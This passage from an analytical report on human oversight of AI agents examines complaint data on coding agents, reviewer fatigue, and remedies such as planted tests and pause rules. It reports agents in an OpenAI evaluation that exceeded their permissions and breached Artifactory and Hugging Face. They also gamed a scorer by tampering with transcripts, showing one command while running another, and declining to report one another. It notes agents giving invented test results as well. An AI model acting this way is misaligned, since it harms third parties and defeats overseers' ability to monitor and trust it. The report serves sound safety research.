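People complain publicly when oversight fails badly enough. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. The reports covered 13 products. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and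 checked its output.

Problems with user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without a prompt, often in what programmers call "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Six reports involved both problems. In one case, a user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

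The reports are more useful for learning how failures happen than for deciding whom to blame. The software that runs the agent was a contributing cause in 218 of the 290 reports and the model in 168, and a report could have several causes. Zhong and colleagues classified 158 of the reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause damage.

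Most of the reports show no attempt by the agent to mislead anyone. Where a report described the agent's reaction to the damage, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened and 21% apologised. The other 11% gave false accounts, such as invented test results. Zhong and colleagues call these lies, but a complaint cannot establish whether the agent intended to deceive. The examples in Anthropic's internal incident log resemble the majority of these cases. They include agents that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and agents that tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these actions to overeagerness.

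These numbers cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because users don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong or damage they haven't noticed. Where the reports showed when the user became aware of the harm, 83% of users had noticed at once, but any collection of complaints would contain mostly obvious damage, however common hidden damage was. Successful reviews are also missing, since a user who reads a prompt and refuses a disastrous command has little to complain about.

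For the same reason, the reports cannot show how dangerous it is to switch off the prompts. Automatic approval figured in 28% of them, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions begin with prompts bypassed. The closeness of these figures doesn't establish that bypassing prompts adds little risk, because the reports cover many products and an earlier period, and a complaint may not mention the user's settings. People may also bypass prompts for work where little can go wrong. A fair comparison would follow similar tasks with and without prompts and count the damage in both groups.

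### What careful checking takes

Some people inspect agents' work far more thoroughly than the practitioners in the survey. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, the team tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary laboratory tasks, then examines their outputs and logs. This team caught an agent using one fly to represent the whole group.

Another task was to label each moment of a fly's walk as "stance", with a leg on the ground, or "swing", with the leg in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, starts with a simple graph. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something went wrong before the labelling. He can then see whether the leg's speed crosses the threshold that separates stance from swing, and whether the labels fall within periods when the fly was walking.

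Ryo also described an error that these checks can miss. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without correcting for this shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors and the graph looks right. Studying the graph more closely would not reveal the mistake, so a reviewer has to know that it can happen in order to check for it.

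Detailed instructions can prevent some mistakes, but writing them takes work. The team argued over whether to give agents only the goal and the data or the method as well. Its supervisor worried that a detailed prompt might "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed prompt used more tokens and so cost more. An everyday user faces the same choice. The agent decides whatever the instructions leave open, and somebody then has to check those decisions.

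This team's job is to find flaws in agents by examining runs after they finish. The fieldwork therefore shows what a good check requires from people with the time and knowledge to make one, but not how often ordinary users check. A laboratory that only wanted its results might well have accepted the one-fly average.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues claim that supervising agents erodes the skills it requires, which implies that a long-time user would review badly even when rested and not busy. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's observation, in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, although the operator must still take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle.

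By the same argument, a programmer who delegates most of the coding to an agent has fewer occasions to weigh evidence or work through a problem. As their skill and their sense of what the software is doing decline, they find it harder to judge the agent's next proposal and start to accept fluent explanations in place of evidence. Beginners may be even worse off, because they may never acquire the skill.

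Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite signs of skill loss in people who use other kinds of automation. In one study that Salerno and colleagues review, students with coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well.

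None of this establishes the full claim. A developer who trusts passing tests may still be able to read the code. The students understood less of the code in front of them, which is different from losing a skill they once had. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but a decline within one session is not evidence of permanent loss. Mitchell and colleagues present no new data, and the argument that less practice leads to worse oversight of agents still rests on an analogy with other automated work. The analogy is reasonable, since skills usually fade without use, but it doesn't show how fast or how far oversight would decline.

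Experienced users interrupt agents more often per turn than less experienced users do, which is mild evidence against the claim that experience with agents erodes people's ability to notice trouble. However, they may mostly be stopping agents that are wasting their time, which takes less skill than spotting a harmful command.

The remedy for poor supervision depends on whether users have lost attention or ability. If they can still judge an action well when they look at it, better tools and fewer interruptions may be enough. If they no longer can, they will also need regular practice at the work they have handed over. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs are necessary, but argue that these would not solve the problem alone because people need the abilities at risk in order to use them.

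A year-long trial could show whether developers who supervise agents lose attention or patience, or lose the ability to find errors. Researchers could give developers unfamiliar logs with planted errors at the start and end of the year, once at their normal working pace and once with unlimited time. If they found fewer errors at the end only when working at their normal pace, they would have lost attention or patience. If they also found fewer with unlimited time, they would have lost ability. A random half of the developers could work one day a week without agents to test whether practice prevents the loss. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, so a year would give each developer about 1,000 hours of exposure.

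## Warnings seen before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

A programmer who runs one agent can usually stop it as soon as something looks wrong, but in a large company the people who notice a problem may not be the ones who decide whether to stop the work. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good case for studying this because OpenAI staff had noticed parts of the problem weeks earlier. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the times of many of the agents' actions to the minute but is much less detailed about what staff saw and decided.

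### From the first note to the shutdown

OpenAI trained and tested many of its agents in environments with no direct access to the internet. The agents could still install software through Artifactory, a package storage service that many of them shared. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents were also using Artifactory to reach the internet.

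Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say which team this was or what the team did next.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

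The agents carried on until they overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. Responders investigating on 5 July found an administrator-level compromise, including an unauthorised user account. They took the service offline, and by the next day OpenAI had rebuilt it, withdrawn the shared password from new work and blocked the weak points it knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which they broke into between 11 and 13 July with the help of access keys that users had accidentally made public.

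None of OpenAI's monitors alerted staff to the break-in. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that led to a stop came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC. It concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI, and nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, and they solved one of their assigned challenges three minutes before the shutdown began. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face access keys among the agents' files. When it asked Hugging Face about them, the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack.

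### Where each warning was lost

OpenAI does not sort these events into kinds of failure, so the last column of this table is an inference from its account:

| Date | Evidence available | What OpenAI did | How the chance was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents' notes to each other, and their written reasoning | Nothing known | Not covered |
| About 26 May | A team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access | Not disclosed | Probably not escalated |
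| 27 June | Responders identified the message board and the route into the network | Let the run continue | Judged acceptable |
| 5–7 July | Responders found the administrator-level compromise | Repaired Artifactory and resumed evaluations | Message board not escalated, so its importance not understood |
| 8–18 July | A new message board, and reasoning that openly discussed the attack | Nothing | Not covered |
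| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement | Asked about its own data | Not understood |

According to OpenAI's earlier figures, its monitor for coding agents read 99.9% of internal coding traffic. OpenAI now says that this kind of monitoring had concentrated on coding and not on research work such as training runs and evaluations. The 99.9% figure therefore didn't measure how much of the company's total agent activity a monitor could see.

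The best evidence of failed escalation comes from early July, when, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Responders had already identified it on 27 June, and another team had seen it about a month before that.

This probably affected the repair. OpenAI treated the compromise of 5 July mainly as a fault in Artifactory and fixed that fault, but the agents' reasons for attacking Artifactory remained. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When the evaluations resumed, agents again faced tasks that they could not pass honestly, and they soon found another way to use Artifactory to cheat.

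The agents had also had practice, because the internal research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when agents had the first message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to this model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on.

The warning in May may have been the most valuable, because someone who acted on it could have changed the training. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched after 7 July. Stopping it would have helped only if that had led someone to ask why the agents had built a message board.

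### What OpenAI leaves unexplained

OpenAI doesn't attribute any of these decisions to fatigue, inattention or automation bias, and it doesn't offer another explanation. It concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, and says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents.

OpenAI does not give several facts that would help in choosing between explanations. It does not say how many other alerts the on-call staff were handling on 27 June, how long they spent on this one, or what reason they gave for letting the run continue. It also doesn't say whether the responders of 5 July had read the findings of 27 June, or who approved the restart. The responders of 27 June seem not to have found the administrator accounts that agents had created the evening before, in which case the problem they accepted was worse than they knew.

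Alert fatigue fits the little that is known about 27 June poorly. A tired responder would be more likely to close the alert unread, but these responders investigated it and correctly identified the cause. Automation bias fits even less well, because the tool raised an alarm and people decided it did not require a stop.

More plausibly, the alert seemed to have an innocent cause. Agents are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, so a responder who traces suspicious scanning to it may consider the matter settled. The alert would then look like one of the benign triggers that security analysts complain about. OpenAI was also used to agents cheating, and describes the fight against it as "a constant effort". Staff who see agents cheat every week could easily take a message board for another example. This is the normalization of deviance that Singh saw in the case. The explanation is still a guess about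 what people were thinking, and the responders' own notes might refute it.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. That is right about the days of the attack, but it leaves out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, when the monitoring worked well enough to get people to look in the right place. Better detection alone would not have changed what they decided then.

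OpenAI responded faster the second time, but the agents sped up even more. OpenAI took Artifactory offline 54 days after the first note on the first message board, and began stopping the runs 11 days after the second board appeared. The agents took 45 days from their first note to gain administrator control of Artifactory, but only two and a half days from the start of the second board to break into Hugging Face. The comparison is rough because the two break-ins are not equivalent.

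### Whom the agents tried to deceive

Within hours of finding each other in July, the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers to the ExploitGym tasks without solving them. To avoid being caught cheating by the automated scorer, they worked hard to make their transcripts look honest, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked.

METR found clear interest in tampering with transcripts in at least 20% of the agents it studied, and in about half of them under a looser definition. It found faked commands in at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7% of the total. All the alterations it found were small and obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". METR saw no agent succeed in changing an earlier part of its transcript.

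In the cases METR saw, agents that explained why they wanted to tamper always named the automated scorer and never a human reader. They also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. METR found very little when it searched for attempts to evade people, and the clearest examples were aimed at Hugging Face rather than at the people responsible for the agents. One agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description.

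The agents did not report each other either. METR found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the hacking, but none that did. One reasoned that there was no user to notify. If OpenAI had given the agents an easy way to report problems, a few might have warned someone, though most showed no sign that they would.

The dates also make it less likely that OpenAI let the work continue because it was deceived. The first tampering that METR considers genuine happened on 9 July, two days after evaluations resumed. Responders already understood by 27 June that the agents were using a message board, so they had not been deceived about that. Earlier tampering is possible, because METR saw only one transcript from before the repair of 6 July, and OpenAI's reviews of past runs found attempts to erase or alter outputs. But nothing in either account suggests that a falsified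 record influenced a decision by OpenAI's staff.

### Two statements about the logs

METR's figure of 7% is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR says that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received from OpenAI.

Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the one METR received. OpenAI might also mean only attempts to change a log afterwards, which METR agrees did not succeed in the period it studied. Or it may mean that the log as a whole remained accurate, because the transcript recorded the steps an agent had to take to prepare its tampering. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so neither document settles the question.

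By 11 July some agents could display one command and run another, so a monitor that read only the commands would have judged an action that never took place. Reading the chain of thought as well would have given it a much better chance of catching the tampering, because the agents discussed it openly there. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged and concluded that only the transcript counted.

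METR's count is probably too low, because its automated search missed some altered transcripts, including one from the agent that had started the main message board. A good enough forgery might leave no trace. METR thinks such forgeries are unlikely, because it would expect to find some half-successful attempts as well, and it found only simple tests.

### What the investigators could and could not check

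Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, but gave them around 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, a copy of the message board's contents, and about $400,000 worth of computing credits. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth. The team traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and from this estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board during the attack.

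The agreement with OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, mostly about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report lists what was out of scope, including how well the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had investigated. What is known about the decisions of 27 June and 7 July therefore comes from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but does not say whether those findings included its staff's decisions.

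The investigators could not question or test the model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. There were also more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. METR found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, Sol did not make clear that an agent's misleading code change was malicious. METR saw no sign that Sol lied, but says it might have missed this.

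This weakness affects the claim that agents rarely tried to deceive humans more than it affects the findings about the message board and the altered outputs, because the messages and false outputs can be inspected directly. The claim about deception rests on searches that found little, run with a model that tended to give generous readings. It agrees with what OpenAI's researchers told METR, but they were not a fully independent check.

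OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

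Critics have called the team too small and the scope too narrow. Some object to the word "independent", since OpenAI chose the dates, could delete text and will decide whether to invite anyone next time. They would prefer a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the fatal Uber crash and does not need a company's goodwill. Others point out that the agents' habit of sharing messages began before the period METR studied, so its transcripts could not show how it arose.

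The criticism of the scope seems right, though it applies more to OpenAI's terms than to METR's work. OpenAI did twice invite the investigators back when they found gaps in the data, and their second and third visits changed the report considerably. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the company's remedies would work. It thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. These aims still concentrate on the agents and the safeguards, and to explain 27 June, an investigator would also need to interview the on-call staff and read what they wrote at the time.

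### Would today's monitor have caught it?

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training runs and evaluations. It claims that if the current system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim is believable within its limits, because the agents hid very little in their reasoning. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board, and another noted that the user had authorised an attack on the test's target server but not on Hugging Face. A competent monitor that read such lines should flag them.

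But OpenAI ran this test after it knew what had happened. It says it used hindsight to make its retrospective reviews better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current monitor benefited from the same work, its result on this attack may overstate how well it would detect a new one. The next group of agents may misbehave in a way that nobody has written a rule for, and they may express less excitement about it.

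OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate. METR says the experiments involved at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a hundred, staff would have had 200 false alerts in a few days. False alarms are especially hard to limit in a hacking test, because the agents' legitimate work looks like an attack.

The second message board began about two and a half days before the first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face. OpenAI says only that the monitor would have sent a page "more than a day" before the leak, so it might have flagged the board almost at once, or only after the agents had worked together for about a day and a half.

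The test also can't show whether a person would have followed OpenAI's new rule about pausing within 30 minutes, because it only replays old transcripts through a monitor. A tool alerted staff on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and they looked into it. An earlier page in July would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run, which the new rule is meant to ensure.

OpenAI also says that, in preliminary tests, the system that reviews risky actions in its coding agent Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined. It says the instructions and software used in its products could reduce models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it examined or how often the reviewer would have stopped harmless work. It had left these product safeguards out of the evaluation,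 partly to measure the models' full capabilities, so the results are better evidence of the risk to customers than of the risk in the next evaluation.

### Stopping the models

OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym completely by the end of 20 July. It reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind most of the attack by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. The oversight was small, but it means OpenAI lacked a complete list of where its most suspect models were running for several days after the reported shutdown.

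OpenAI later paused some of its other training. These shutdowns were far broader than anything it did in May or June, when staff had seen the message board but nobody outside the company had complained. By 20 July, another company had been broken into and was investigating. The shutdowns therefore show that OpenAI will act on visible harm to someone else, but they are weaker evidence of how it would treat a warning like the one of 27 June, which came before any known victim and had a convenient explanation.

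Anthropic found three similar incidents when it searched its own data. These seem to reflect failures at an earlier stage of the monitoring pipeline, in coverage or selection, because the evidence must have been in the company's records before the search. OpenAI's staff had seen the behaviour and decided that it was acceptable, but nothing known about the three incidents shows that Anthropic's staff had done the same.

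The escape of Claude Mythos Preview was also different, because Anthropic recognised what had happened and disclosed it. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. A responder who finds one today therefore has precedents that OpenAI's on-call staff lacked in June.

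## Which remedies have been tested

Each remedy addresses a particular failure, and most can cause a new one. A remedy that only gets people to read more alerts might help an engineer who has stopped reading permission prompts, but it would not have helped OpenAI's responders on 27 June, who opened the alert, investigated it and let the run continue. Few researchers have tested these remedies on people who monitor agents, so much of the evidence comes from airports and hospitals.

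### Planted test cases

Airport X-ray machines can insert a stored image of a gun, bomb or knife into the picture of a passenger's bag, a practice called threat image projection. Airports typically do this for 1–4% of bags. A screener who reports a threat learns at once whether it was fake, and the software records every fake the screener misses. The fakes make it possible to measure screeners' attention, since real threats are too rare for that. They might also improve detection by making threats seem more common.

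The evidence for the first use is good. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on the planted images was one standard deviation above average had almost 50% higher odds of catching the item in a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted images. Planted cases are therefore better for comparing reviewers than for estimating how many real threats get through.

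Buser and colleagues needed roughly 100 fakes per screener to compare screeners roughly, and on average more than 200 to compare them reliably enough for the results to affect somebody's job. An engineer who approves 200 requests a day handles about 26,000 in six months, so 100 fakes would be only 0.4% of the total. A company could reasonably add that many, provided the harness never carries out a fake command that someone approves.

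It is less clear that planted cases improve detection. Airport screeners' hit rate on the fakes rose over four years, but they may only have learned to recognise the fakes. Laboratory experiments can test whether detection itself improved by counting only the targets that weren't planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary pictures contained a T. When the experimenters mixed 50 pictures with planted Ts into 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the planted Ts, students found more of the ordinary Ts without raising noticeably more false alarms.

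The benefit was narrow, however. When students had to look for either a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted pictures contained it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which water bottles in 44% of pictures did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. A company that plants destructive commands may make its reviewers good at spotting deletions without helping them understand why agents have built a message board.

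Chen and Howe also tested whether planted cases could replace a second reader in breast screening. In one condition, two volunteers searched each image for a simulated tumour. In the other, one volunteer searched each image and used the saved effort to search planted images, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, planting increased both correct detections and false alarms, which suggests that it mostly made people more willing to say "yes". Only seven pairs did the initial searching, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Two other studies, one with professional cytologists and one with baggage screeners, found that short bursts of frequent targets did make people better at telling targets from non-targets.

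*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to stop searchers missing rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. By its count, only these bursts worked, and they also increased false alarms. More false alarms may be acceptable when a miss means a lost database, but a reviewer who queries one harmless command in ten will soon face pressure to stop.

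The number of planted items matters too. Becker and colleagues planted one picture for every five ordinary ones. At that rate, the engineer with 200 requests a day would also get 40 fakes. Measuring reviewers takes few fakes, but reproducing the laboratory benefit might take far more than anyone would tolerate.

Feedback can also make reviewers less willing to report problems. If they are told the result of every case, they mostly hear that nothing was wrong and may come to expect that. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback on each decision. In one experiment, on recognising abnormal blood cells, this happened to experts as well as novices. It seems safer to give feedback on the planted cases and any misses that are discovered than to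 confirm every harmless approval.

Planting test problems can also teach people to mistake real problems for tests. Many of the moderate alerts from OpenAI's coding monitor came from staff deliberately provoking misbehaviour, and a responder who has seen twenty such alerts may be slow to react to the next. Conversely, airport screeners can wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the machine indicates that the object they reported wasn't a planted fake.

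In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests that companies plant errors in AI output and share the results anonymously with the team, but cites no trial of the method. Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a planted command, measured the problem but did not test whether planting errors reduces it. A covert test like the airport's would cover more than a planted prompt because it would follow a staged incident through to the decision to stop, which is the step that failed on 27 June.

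### Fewer and better-ranked alerts

Removing false alarms should help reviewers who have stopped trusting the monitor. In the gauge-watching experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose alarm was often false did worse than students with no alarm. In Turan's simulation, the safest escalation rate was well below 100%, but that result depends on an assumed fatigue curve.

Hospitals provide some evidence from real work. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to detect dangerous drug combinations. One showed every alert in the same way, and the other sorted them by severity. Clinicians complied with 10% of alerts at the first hospital and 29% at the second. For the most severe alerts, compliance was 34% and 100%, but the second hospital's software blocked those orders, so the 100%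 doesn't measure attention. The comparison of moderately severe alerts is more informative, and compliance with those was also 10% and 29%. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and higher compliance does not necessarily mean fewer injured patients.

Cutting alerts by dropping the ones people ignore most is risky, as the study by Nanji and colleagues shows. A hospital that went by override rates would have silenced both the allergy alerts, which clinicians were usually right to dismiss, and the kidney alerts, which they were usually wrong to dismiss. Before silencing an agent alert, a company needs to review a sample of the dismissed cases to find out whether the dismissals were right.

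Once the alerts are gone, reviewers may also assume that all is well. Occasional random audits of unflagged runs would give them some evidence of whether that is true. No published trial seems to have measured how much people who monitor agents miss after their alerts are reduced.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

One remedy is to have reviewers record an opinion before they see the AI's verdict, so that they cannot just copy it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and others that make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which matters if staff can ask for the setting to be switched off.

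Recording a first opinion doesn't stop people from abandoning it for the AI's, as the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment sometimes did, or from growing more confident in a wrong answer, as Recchia's freelancers did. A company could require reviewers to give a written reason whenever they change their answer, though tired reviewers might soon start pasting in the same reason each time.

The method is also awkward to apply to a queue of alerts. The monitor flagged everything in the queue, so reviewers know its verdict before they open a case. To hide the verdict, a company would have to mix in unflagged runs. If half of the 200 cases read each day at the hypothetical company were unflagged, reviewers would catch about half as many bad trajectories from a random queue, but the company would learn something about what its monitor misses.

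Having people judge an action before they see the monitor's verdict makes more sense where the monitor labels actions "safe" and a person confirms them. Even there, it only addresses deference to the monitor. Anthropic's testers never saw the classifier's verdict but still approved nearly all the dangerous commands it had let through.

### Prompts that state consequences

An approval prompt usually names a command or a file and leaves the user to work out what will happen. Hossain and colleagues designed one that explains what will happen. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action and recipient, and combines the relevant earlier steps into one statement. In the invoice case, it states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The prompt doesn't call this a violation, so the user has to compare it with the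 instruction to send only summary totals. The user can also open the logged events the statement is based on.

They gave each of four prompts to 20 volunteers. The third prompt contained the same facts as the fourth but listed them in order of time, so the difference between those two shows the effect of organising the evidence:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
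|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| With the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| With the restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| With the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. The new prompt took a few seconds less to review than the log and was about as tiring. Both were much more demanding than the short description, which is a drawback for someone who sees hundreds of prompts a day.

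The consequence statement also didn't help with the most complicated cases. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they had the log or the consequence statement. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three files on its way out.

The volunteers always saw correct statements. In practice a monitor has to produce them, and a wrong one could create the automation bias that the prompt is supposed to prevent. In a separate test, the monitor missed 10.8% of violations. If it missed the same share in the volunteers' cases, and they approved every request it missed, their overall rate of unsafe approvals would be about 32.4% (0.892 × 24.2% + 10.8%), which is no improvement over the plain log. People would probably catch some of those requests, but nobody has tested how many. Hossain and colleagues call for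 a study with deliberately wrong summaries.

### Letting a classifier approve

If people approve nearly everything, a company can hand most approvals to an AI model and keep the person for exceptions. Anthropic does this with auto mode, and OpenAI with a similar system for Codex called auto-review. Published results differ enormously with the test:

| System | Who measured it, and on what | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
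|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Anthropic: 52 overeager actions and 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff's agents | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | Anthropic: commands planted in 1,053 testers' sessions | 11% | Not given |
| Auto mode | An outside test of deliberately ambiguous cases, as BestHub reports | 81% | 19.8% |
| Auto-review | OpenAI: replays of runs from the July attack | "Most" flagged | Not given |
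| Monitor used as a gate | Hossain and colleagues: 120 violating and 120 harmless steps | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The second row is the most useful because it compares the classifier with people who faced the same commands. People approved 86% of them, while the classifier missed 11%, which is a large improvement even if we discount the result because the company selling the classifier ran the comparison. The outside test indicates that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly an action breaks the user's instructions.

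At a block rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless actions that need checking has about a 55% chance of at least one needless block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). Such a block is a nuisance if the agent finds another permitted route, but it becomes dangerous if annoyed users switch the checks off, as many already do with permission prompts.

Hossain and colleagues also tested a gate that enforces a monitor's verdicts without human review. Without the gate, two small agents carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs containing planted malicious instructions. With it, they did so in 6 and 7. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks with the gate on. These tests used scripted tasks and complete logs. When the logs were incomplete, the monitor detected 64% of violations spanning several steps, down from 86%.

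Having a person review the commands that a classifier let through added little protection in Anthropic's test. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier had passed. If they had reviewed everything it passed, the share of dangerous commands getting through would have fallen from 11.0% to 10.4%. For this kind of command, the person's time would be better spent on a few requests with more evidence.

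The misses that remain with a classifier are also more alike than those of inattentive engineers, who overlook different things on different days. Every copy of the classifier may, for example, wrongly treat "clean up" as permission to overwrite shared work. Users who trust the classifier will probably stop watching for such mistakes, so the company has to look for them in its logs.

### When nobody answers, stop

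The response rules that OpenAI published after the Hugging Face attack make pausing the default when people are unsure. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If the paged teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

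Under the old practice, a run continued unless someone decided to stop it, so a responder who was distracted, tired or too easily reassured had the same effect as one who had approved the run. The new rule pauses a run when there is doubt, which loses computing time and frustrates researchers but keeps the harm from growing while people investigate. On 19 July, paging a responder at the time of the alert and pausing the run 30 minutes later would have stopped the agents about five hours sooner.

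The rule still depends on someone answering the page and pausing the run. OpenAI said in August that it was building a system to terminate evaluations automatically when paged staff don't respond within a short time. Only that system would protect against complete inattention, and only when a monitor has flagged the activity as severe. If the notification also takes its full 30 minutes, an agent has an hour to act, which is ample time to do most of the damage seen in earlier incidents.

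The new rule has another gap, because "false positive" is ambiguous. On 27 June the tool correctly reported the scanning, and the responders found an explanation that seemed acceptable. The rule would have required a pause if a false positive means only that the reported behaviour didn't happen. But the term might also cover real behaviour with an apparently innocent cause, in which case the same responders could have made the same decision. OpenAI says it is writing rules on which behaviours require escalation and who may approve a restart, and these will probably matter as much as the deadline.

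False alarms are the main threat to such a rule. A pause is worth its cost when

(probability that the alert is real) × (harm averted) > (probability that it is false) × (cost of a needless pause)

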